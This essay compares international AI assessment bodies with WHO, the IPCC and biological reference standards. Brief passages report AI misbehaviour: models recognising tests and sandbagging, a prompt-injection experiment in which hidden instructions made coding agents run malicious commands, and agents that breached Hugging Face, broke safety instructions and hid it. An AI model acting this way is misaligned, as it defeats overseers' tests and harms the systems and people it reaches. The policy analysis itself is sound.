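At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to back a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain provided the secretariat. The UK government described the interim version, from May 2024, as the first time countries had come together to build a shared scientific understanding of the subject. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. The field moved too fast for a yearly report, so the team added short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November.

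The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations sat on its advisory panel, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). The nominees comment on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what the text says. Australia's nominee was the research director of a national science laboratory. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

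The 2026 edition treats several findings as well established. Models kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and work without supervision. Progress was uneven, so a system that solves olympiad problems can still fail at much simpler tasks. Hackers have used AI in real attacks. Pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested.

Other questions remain in dispute. Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of future AI systems, and economists disagree about how many jobs AI will replace. It is also unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. The evidence on pathogens is harder to interpret. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help novices make biological weapons. That uncertainty justifies precaution,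 but it is not necessarily evidence that the models would help. The Boston laboratory trial, which used models from the same year, found no clear effect on whether novices completed the core tasks.

In a session on the report, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*, Bengio argued for assessing risk separately for each capability because performance is uneven. A model could get a high risk rating for hacking and a low one for virology, a difference that a single overall grade would hide. Another speaker said the report aims to provide a "ground truth" and deliberately avoids prescribing policy.

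### How the UN Scientific Panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, has a more formal mandate. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created it in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes forty members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed.

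The panel synthesises existing research, and only on civilian AI. It therefore treats malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate. If a government used AI to develop a biological weapon, the panel could not assess it. WHO was similarly unable to assess the secret Soviet smallpox programme.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but voted on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations record, 117 states voted in favour, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and only Paraguay and the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, voted against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

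### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It released the report on 1 July. The panel announced at the launch that its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The first main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Scores this high make a test less useful for telling the most capable models apart. Models may also have memorised published answers, or may do worse on purpose when they recognise a test of dangerous abilities. Government experts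 mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The report then covers who builds AI and who benefits. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Access to a model does little by itself. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it prevented blindness because a care network could already treat the patients. The effects on jobs also vary by country. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

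The remaining findings concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), disinformation and human rights. The panel judges that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. In one set of experiments, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel also estimates that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the global South.

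What the panel calls an "evidence dilemma" runs through all this. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late. The panel takes the idea from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

The UN report states some of its uncertainties explicitly. On pathogens, it finds that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood, which is close to what a low GRADE rating would convey. Elsewhere, it gives readers much less help in judging the evidence. It lists the Indian screening programme alongside a claim that AI improved the monitoring of human-wildlife conflict by 65%, without indicating which is better supported.

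The report also shows signs of haste. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body says roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only in the United States. A minister who reads only the summary will get the wrong version. Someone would probably have caught the discrepancy in a longer review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, in September 2026. It examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. The brief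 does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. This is a sound way to write about a danger with few precedents, and better than the way WHO wrote about airborne transmission of Covid-19.

### Scientific credibility and political acceptance

Scientists must be able to trust a panel's methods, and governments must accept that it addresses their concerns. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility. He adds that governments may ignore a panel that is completely cut off from them.

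In the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists keep control of the evidence. A full cycle takes six to seven years. Government approval can weaken the text. In 2014, for example, governments approving one summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the longer report kept them. But a government that has approved every line finds it harder to dispute the science later.

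The negotiators of the UN Scientific Panel disagreed over how much influence governments should have on it. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed to keep technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to administration, because UN agencies compete for money and for authority over digital policy. The governments eventually adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would make its own rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules.

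| | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | How often | Recommends action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | Chair and writers | Yearly, with updates | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints | The panel | Yearly, with briefs | No |
| IPCC | Governments and other organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | Governments approve the summary | Every six to seven years | No |
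| WHO guidelines | WHO departments | WHO's review committee | As needed | Yes |

Line-by-line approval by governments would work badly for reports on AI. The IPCC approves its summaries by consensus, which gives any determined government a lot of power over the wording. The panel's preliminary report describes how American companies dominate the field and how little outsiders can check their safety tests. The United States seems very unlikely to approve those passages after voting against the panel's members. Even if it did, a report that took six years would describe models no longer in use.

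WHO's arrangement lies between the two. The World Health Assembly sets priorities but does not vote on each guideline. Governments accept the advice partly because they belong to the organisation that issues it. Their link to the UN panel is weaker, consisting of the General Assembly's vote on appointments and its exchanges with the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year.

### Disputes over independence

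Oweke points out that four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. There is a reasonable case for including such people, since much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside companies. WHO's guideline rules allow company staff to provide information but keep them out of the decisions. The September brief made the problem more concrete, because the panel was judging a named company. Under WHO's rules, someone would have had to decide whether each of the four could take part.

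Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the broader criticism a week after the preliminary report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Tucker and colleagues note that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that it includes no declarations of members' interests. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but does not require those disclosures to be published. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to have a standing committee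 that can exclude members from particular topics.

They also asked whether governments filter the panel's findings. The panel's preliminary report says that its members had full discretion over the content, and the September press release adds that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The secretariat's role is less settled. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, yet that office now coordinates it. As a safeguard, the three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

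Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but then relies on developers' claims as evidence. This is partly right, since the report's account of dangerous hacking abilities relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its own Mythos model, though it also uses bug counts from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The complaint that the panel puts catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harm is weaker, because most of the eight main findings concern concentration, inequality, disinformation and rights. The launch publicity may have given a different impression. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, opened with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophe. The request that the panel explain how it ranks topics is still fair.

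The dispute over money grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close links with donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies it has assessed. According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's general defence is that its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A tie to a donor does not show that the donor changed a finding, but readers cannot rule that out from a promise they have no way to check. Published declarations of interests would let them compare each member's interests with the passages that member worked on.

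Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different objection, about the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act put the word "designed" back. The UN panel instead describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them. Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI appear to act by itself, and that policymakers who rely on it will lose sight of the people responsible.

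The panel has a partial defence in the rest of the report, which states that private firms make many decisions about training data and safeguards internally and, as Salvaggio acknowledges, names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. But lawmakers copy definitions more often than findings. The EU, for example, borrowed most of the wording of the OECD's definition. The panel could easily fix its definition by adding that people design these systems and choose what they are trained to do.

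### Whether governments have used the reports

The British government made clear use of the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. After the report came out, the government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, and in June 2019 a new law committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050.

The clearest example of an international AI panel's work influencing law comes from California. In 2025 a group of experts convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy that drew on the first International AI Safety Report. State legislators then used the group's recommendations in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The International AI Safety Report's influence was indirect, however, and the law might have passed without it.

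The best-documented use of the UN panel's work so far is in speeches. At the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's report, about speed, power and truth (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*, transcript). He then called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks. He also proposed a pledge to protect children from AI, but presented it as building on the work of the UN, member states and others, not on the panel's report in particular.

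The word "baseline" was already causing confusion. The panel's co-chairs had described their report as a common baseline, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They meant shared evidence, while Guterres was asking for tests and minimum requirements, which the panel has no mandate to set.

### What a WHO-like body would add

The most obvious thing a WHO-style panel would add is recommendations. The UN panel is not supposed to make any, but its report contains some, such as that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. A WHO guideline panel would have to say which incentives it had compared, how certain the evidence was, what the costs were and how strongly it recommended them. The ban on recommendations has left the UN panel without a procedure for the ones it makes.

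A mandate to recommend would also make the body more controversial. Governments agreed to the UN panel without a vote, on terms that made its reports non-prescriptive. Even so, the United States opposed the appointments six months later. One solution is to leave assessment to the existing panel and have a separate body turn its findings into advice, so that governments that reject the advice can still accept the evidence. WHO divided its work on aspartame in a similar way.

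A permanent staff would help with more ordinary problems. Resolution 79/325 requires the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invites voluntary donations. The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat, of whom nine are rapporteurs from various UN bodies and only three are assigned to editing and drafting. It also says the panel could not have done its work without its donors. At a review during the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. More staff could check figures, search the literature systematically and keep each finding up to date. They would not be enough to make the panel independent, since WHO also relies heavily on donors, but a regular budget would reduce the panel's need to raise money while it writes.

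The most important addition would probably be data. Both AI panels depend on what others choose to study and publish. Climate scientists can do a great deal with published research because public agencies run weather stations and satellites, but AI researchers have much less to work with because developers hold the most important results. WHO also produces evidence itself. In 2020 it organised Solidarity, a trial of Covid-19 treatments that enrolled more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries and found within months that four repurposed drugs did little or nothing to prevent deaths in hospital.

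An AI body could do the same for the pathogen question by commissioning a new novice trial with current models in several countries at once. The body would need laboratories and a larger budget than either panel has. It would also need developers' cooperation, because a useful trial requires models with the biology filters turned off, as in Boston, and a body with no power over developers would have to ask for that access each time.

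## Common tests and units of measurement

Even if several countries ran the same novice trial, their results might not be comparable. Suppose novices in London succeeded twice as often as novices in Singapore. The model might have helped the London novices more, or their assessors might have been more lenient about what counted as success. Biologists have had this problem with serums, hormones and vaccines for more than a century. A little-known function of WHO is to address it by providing laboratories with ampoules of reference material, against which they measure their own samples.

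### How International Units work

A chemist can weigh the aspirin in a tablet. But a serum is a mixture of many molecules, only some of which fight the disease, so biologists measure its effect instead. For example, they test how far they can dilute it before it stops protecting cells from a virus. A reading of 320 means the serum still worked at one part in 320. The reading also depends on the cells, the virus and the cut-off the laboratory uses, so two competent laboratories can get very different numbers from the same sample.

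In the 1890s the German physician Paul Ehrlich created a standard unit of strength for diphtheria antitoxin. He dried a batch, stored it in sealed tubes and defined the unit by that batch. The League of Nations adopted an international standard for the antitoxin in 1922 and one for insulin a few years later, and WHO eventually took over the work. An International Unit (IU) is a fixed share of the biological effect of one reference material.

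In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each test the same blood sample and the reference, to which WHO has assigned a strength of 1,000 IU per millilitre.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for the sample | 320 | 80 |
| Reading for the reference | 640 | 160 |
| Sample divided by reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result in IU per millilitre | 500 | 500 |

The raw readings differ fourfold, yet both laboratories report that the sample is half as strong as the reference. This works because of an assumption about proportions. If the true strengths are *s* for the sample and *r* for the reference, and a laboratory's method multiplies everything by some factor *k*, then

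*(k × s) ÷ (k × r) = s ÷ r*

and *k* drops out. Nobody needs to know what *k* is or why it differs between laboratories, but it must be the same for the sample and the reference. Suppose that laboratory B's method misses half the antibodies in the sample and none of those in the reference. It would then read 40 and 160 and report 250 IU, and the two laboratories would disagree again.

### The first standard for Covid-19 antibodies

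In 2020, developers of Covid-19 vaccines were publishing antibody results that nobody could compare. *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples, all vaccines built on modified cold viruses. On tests of how strongly antibodies bind to the coronavirus, the average reading was 157 for Oxford's vaccine, 657 for CanSino's and 14,703 for two doses of the Russian one. That makes the Russian vaccine look more than ninety times as potent as Oxford's. On neutralisation tests, which measure whether antibodies stop the virus from infecting cells, the Russian average was 49, while Oxford's was 218 by one method and 51 by a stricter one. All three vaccines clearly produced antibodies, but nobody could tell which produced the most.

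By May 2020, WHO had a stopgap reagent made from the plasma of one recovered COVID-19 patient, and more than 250 users received it. In July, laboratories began testing a candidate for the full standard, a pool of plasma from 11 recovered patients, alongside a range of other samples. They used their usual methods, 125 in all, and sent the data to a central team of statisticians. Knezevic and colleagues count 44 laboratories in 15 countries, while WHO (2020) gives 51. The neutralisation results varied widely between laboratories, but much less once the statisticians divided each laboratory's results by its reading for the candidate. Partly for this reason, WHO's expert committee adopted the candidate as the standard on 10 December 2020 and assigned it an arbitrary value of 250 IU per ampoule.

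Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) makes and stores the ampoules for WHO. By July 2021, it had sent more than 2,400 of them to 581 customers in 46 countries. Stocks ran out the next month, according to WHO (2022). NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2022) describes the replacement, which came from seven people who had recovered from COVID-19 in 2020. Its makers chose the plasma to match the strength of the first standard.

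A country can keep its own standard and still take part in WHO's system. China approved one in September 2020, before WHO had finished, and assigned it 1,000 Chinese units per millilitre. *The first Chinese national standards for SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibody* reports that one laboratory later measured it as 629 IU. The United States made a national standard and calibrated it to WHO's, according to *Lack of harmonisation in immunological data*. Scientists in both countries can therefore convert their results through the same British ampoule. Neither government has to adopt the other's unit, which may be the system's most attractive feature for AI.

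WHO cannot make anyone use the International Unit (IU). Knezevic and colleagues, several of whom work for WHO or NIBSC, complain that researchers have long treated comparability as "an optional extra". They want regulators, funders, ethics committees and medical journals to insist on results in IU. A common measurement for AI would probably need similar support from outside the body that issued it.

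### Where proportionality breaks down for antibodies

The assumption about proportions holds only for tests that measure much the same thing. Scientists later compared the stopgap reagent with the full standard, which counts as 1,000 units per millilitre both for neutralising the virus and for binding to the part of it that attaches to human cells. The reagent measured about 1,300 for neutralisation but only 502 for binding. Some antibodies bind without blocking infection, and others block infection at sites that a given binding test does not include. WHO's committee initially assigned International Units only for neutralisation and asked for more data on binding. In the meantime, laboratories used a separate binding unit for each viral protein.

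Even within one kind of test, the standard helped only partly. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* describes several early checks. Perkmann and colleagues ran five binding tests on people who had received one dose of the Pfizer vaccine and found that the standard did not significantly improve agreement between them. Infantino and colleagues studied a mix of patients and vaccinated people and found better agreement on average, but warned that the tests were still not interchangeable. *Monoclonal Antibodies as SARS-CoV-2 Serology Standards* adds that dividing results by a common material does not show how uncertain each result is.

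*Assessment of the Biological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Genetic Variation* reports that a reagent of pooled plasma from early in the pandemic was about 60 times weaker against the first Omicron variant than against the original virus, and 420 to 450 times weaker against two later variants. Because the virus had changed, the reagent's strength against the original was no longer a guide to its strength against the virus in circulation. WHO's 2022 project therefore also covered a set of reference samples for antibodies to the new variants.

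### A shared vocabulary for causes of death

Measurements also need agreed categories. The International Classification of Diseases grew out of a list of causes of death that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893. WHO has maintained it since 1948, and the eleventh revision took effect in 2022. WHO also sets the rule for which cause to count when a death involves more than one. Statisticians count the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. When a patient with lung cancer dies of pneumonia, the underlying cause is usually the cancer.

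The daily Covid-19 death counts of 2020 show why such rules matter. England at first counted anyone who died after testing positive, even if they died months later of something else. In August the government limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which immediately cut the British total by more than 5,000. Other countries used different rules, so rankings of countries by Covid-19 deaths partly reflected how each country defined such a death.

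Revising a disease classification can make death statistics hard to compare over time. The eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases moved stroke from diseases of the circulation to diseases of the nervous system, so a country that adopts it will appear to have fewer circulatory deaths. Statisticians measure this effect by coding a sample of deaths under both versions. When AI testers replace a test, they could likewise run the old and new versions on the same models.

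AI governance does not have an agreed vocabulary yet. At the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, a speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said the company had tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules and found it harder than expected. He said that "transparency" in an international technical standard means that a model's decisions can be explained, while in the European Union's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. The two rules have a similar purpose, but a company could satisfy one and fail the other. He concluded that the matching has to go two or three levels down, to the individual controls that each rule requires.

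A Japanese government adviser was more optimistic. Japan has been comparing the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from Southeast Asian countries, and he said the work had found far more similarities than gaps. Both accounts can be true, because frameworks that agree on broad aims may still require different tests. A shared vocabulary for evaluations would have to define details such as who counts as a novice, how many attempts a model gets, and whether a partly correct answer is a success. Reports of AI incidents would also need agreed categories.

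### An AI reference model and the ARC-AGI-3 results

The closest AI equivalent of the ampoule would be a reference model, an AI model that anyone can download and nobody changes. Every laboratory would test it alongside the new model. Unlike plasma, it would never run out, because its files can be copied. The laboratories could also agree on a fixed test set-up or report their results on a shared scale.

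Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that dividing by a reference model would not work well. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives models a series of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Software usually called a harness passes information between the game and the model and controls what the model can remember.

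ARC Prize uses two kinds of harness, as it explains in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses features that the model's own developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the latest scores:

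| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not list the set-up. The score is far above Claude's standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapted set-up.

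Claude leads by 11 points on the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 leads by about 2 on the adapted ones. Suppose two laboratories use Gemini as their reference model. The laboratory with the standard set-up divides 70.3 by 49.8 and reports that GPT-6.2 is 1.41 times as good as the reference. The one with the adapted set-ups divides 100 by 97.5 and gets 1.03. The same calculation for Claude gives 1.63 on the standard set-up and 1.00 on the adapted ones. Both laboratories have followed the WHO method correctly, but they disagree about the size of the differences and which model is best.

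Part of the problem is that scores cannot exceed 100%, which squeezes strong models together. Statistical scales can spread them out again, but they cannot correct a reversed ranking. The more serious problem is that changing the set-up does not multiply every score by the same factor. Some models lose more than others when they cannot keep their earlier reasoning, and the factor varies even for a single model. When ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, the adapted set-up raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest level, a factor of 1.6, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low level, a factor of 5.6.

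The companies and ARC Prize have argued about which test set-up is fair. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up, and 38.3% once it could retain its reasoning and condense old material. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled. The choice also matters commercially. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on an adapted set-up to announce the era of artificial general intelligence, a claim that ARC Prize declined to make, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

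A safety body should also publish scores from both standard and adapted set-ups. The standard set-up is better for comparing developers, but it can badly understate what a model can do, and a criminal will use whichever software works best. For GPT-6 Astra, the best run with an adapted set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. For a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the score from the strongest known set-up would usually be more relevant.

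A reference model could still help catch laboratory errors. If everyone knows roughly what a frozen model scores on a given set-up, a laboratory that gets a very different result has probably made a mistake. Several frozen models, from weak to strong, would be better than one, because an error may show up only at one end of the range. WHO issued a similar panel alongside its antibody standard, with samples ranging from high antibody levels to none.

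People can also serve as the reference. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to establish how many actions a typical person needs. The evaluation group METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In the Boston novice trial, the reference was the group without AI. Laboratories in other countries could report how much better their AI group did than their own control group, which would remove some of the effects of different equipment and grading. Results could still vary with the novices' backgrounds, since those with some laboratory experience may gain more or less from a model.

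### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

NIBSC can send its ampoules to anyone, because knowing what is in an ampoule does not help a laboratory change its strength. An AI test, by contrast, loses much of its value once its questions and answers are online, where they can enter a new model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a known test without copying the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation therefore reports the best scores only on tasks it has not published.

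Keeping test questions secret also creates problems, however. Outsiders cannot check the questions for errors or bias, and running a test on a developer's own computers exposes the questions to that developer. An international body would have to share tests with many governments while keeping them from a few companies, some of which work closely with those governments. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, and to keep the other questions secret and replace them regularly.

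Plasma also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently, so two laboratories could agree and both be wrong. A reference model would not correct for this, because an older model may not notice a test that a newer one detects. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with how models behave in ordinary use, but they cannot remove the problem with a simple calculation.

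### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest equivalent to WHO's antibody study has come from a network of government AI institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work better, but people still use variants of the old one.

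In the first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's freely available model. Using the same model was the equivalent of sending every laboratory the same ampoule. The institutes tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method and in how testers optimised the model affected the results.

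The second exercise covered two freely available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The institutes checked, among other things, whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The reliability of the graders also varied. The institutes used both people and AI models to judge the answers, and the two did not always agree. The institutes concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

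In 2025 a third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on how well the models did.

These exercises are valuable mainly because they identified what a common method has to specify. Unlike WHO's study, which produced an ampoule and a unit, they did not produce a standard that other laboratories can order and use. WHO also had far more laboratories, and a committee with the authority to adopt the result. The institutes were still sensible to study methods before ranking models, given how much a harness alone can change a score.

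### Proposals at the United Nations

At the July 2026 session, the co-chair from Costa Rica proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability", to be in place before the 2027 Global Dialogue. It has five parts:

- shared terminology
- comparable classifications of risk
- consistent documentation
- compatible incident reporting
- methods for evaluating models in many languages

Later, countries would work towards accepting the results of each other's tests, audits and certificates. She did not ask them to adopt identical rules, and she wanted poorer countries to be able to introduce the measures gradually. She argued for including poorer countries because the countries and companies with the most computing power also influence which risks are measured and in which languages. The network's second exercise supports her point about languages.

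Most of the list concerns vocabulary and paperwork, so it is realistic for a first year. Only the last item is a method of measurement, and accepting other countries' test results would require much more agreement on set-ups than any of the five items does. The other co-chair, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggested connecting the UN Scientific Panel to the network of institutes, which already has some of the necessary experience.

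The New York University proposal, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), is more ambitious. Its Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework would combine existing technical work, including the G7's, into a common system for testing frontier models. The panel would develop the framework with national regulators and write briefs on safety thresholds and testing protocols. Governments would then negotiate a final text, with the whole process completed within 24 months. A separate annex would set a minimum for what developers document and disclose, and provide templates for recognising other countries' assessments.

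The plan relies on institutions to do work that governments did not design them for. Camelli and de Mooij describe the panel as validating safety data, defining evaluation protocols and recommending benchmarks, but its mandate is to summarise existing research without prescribing anything. They also acknowledge that the Global Dialogue is not a negotiating forum and has no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments could change both mandates, though this would reopen the arguments they had when they created the panel.

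Camelli and de Mooij would leave technical assessment exclusively to the panel, which has no laboratory. WHO's committee decides what value an ampoule has, but NIBSC prepares the material, stores it, answers customers' questions and makes a new batch when stocks run low. An AI body could divide the work in the same way, with a committee of experts approving each test and its set-up, and one national institute maintaining it. The institute would keep the questions secret, run the frozen models and publish corrections. Different institutes could maintain different tests, so that no single government controlled all of them.

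## Reporting dangerous events and declaring emergencies

An AI model may cause harm despite having been tested, and governments then need to hear about it quickly from a source they trust. WHO alerts governments to disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries. The procedure is well designed, but governments and WHO have both been late to use it.

### How a report reaches WHO

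Reporting starts locally. Every state must be able to notice when more people fall ill or die than is normal for the time and place, and to pass that information up to the capital. National officials must then assess any urgent report within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024), which reproduces the latest amendments to the rules. Annex 2 of the IHR sorts events into three groups:

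- A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. The state must always report it.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and a few other diseases. Officials must always put these through the four questions below.
- Any other event that might matter internationally, including one with an unknown cause. These also go through the four questions. The 2024 amendments single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how Covid-19 first appeared.

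PAHO's *Risk assessment*, a guide from WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives the questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few cases of an unknown fever in a port city could meet this test before anyone has died, because the event is unusual and likely to spread. The 24 hours start when the state finishes its assessment, so it can take up to 72 hours to notify WHO after an urgent report reaches the capital. There is no limit on how long the outbreak may have gone unnoticed before that.

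WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) let the organization use newspaper stories, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports without waiting for governments to report an event. Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. A state that finds an imported case must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so a neighbour can expose an outbreak that the country of origin has concealed.

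WHO generally does not share a government's official notification with other states until the Director-General declares an emergency or certain other conditions apply. This lets a government report early without immediately alarming its trading partners. But if the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. The wording was "may" before the 2024 amendments.

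### How the Director-General declares an emergency

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, after consulting the affected state. If they agree that it does, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on what countries should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare a PHEIC.

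The committee includes at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state can present its case but cannot ask for the meeting to be postponed. The Director-General can overrule the committee. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

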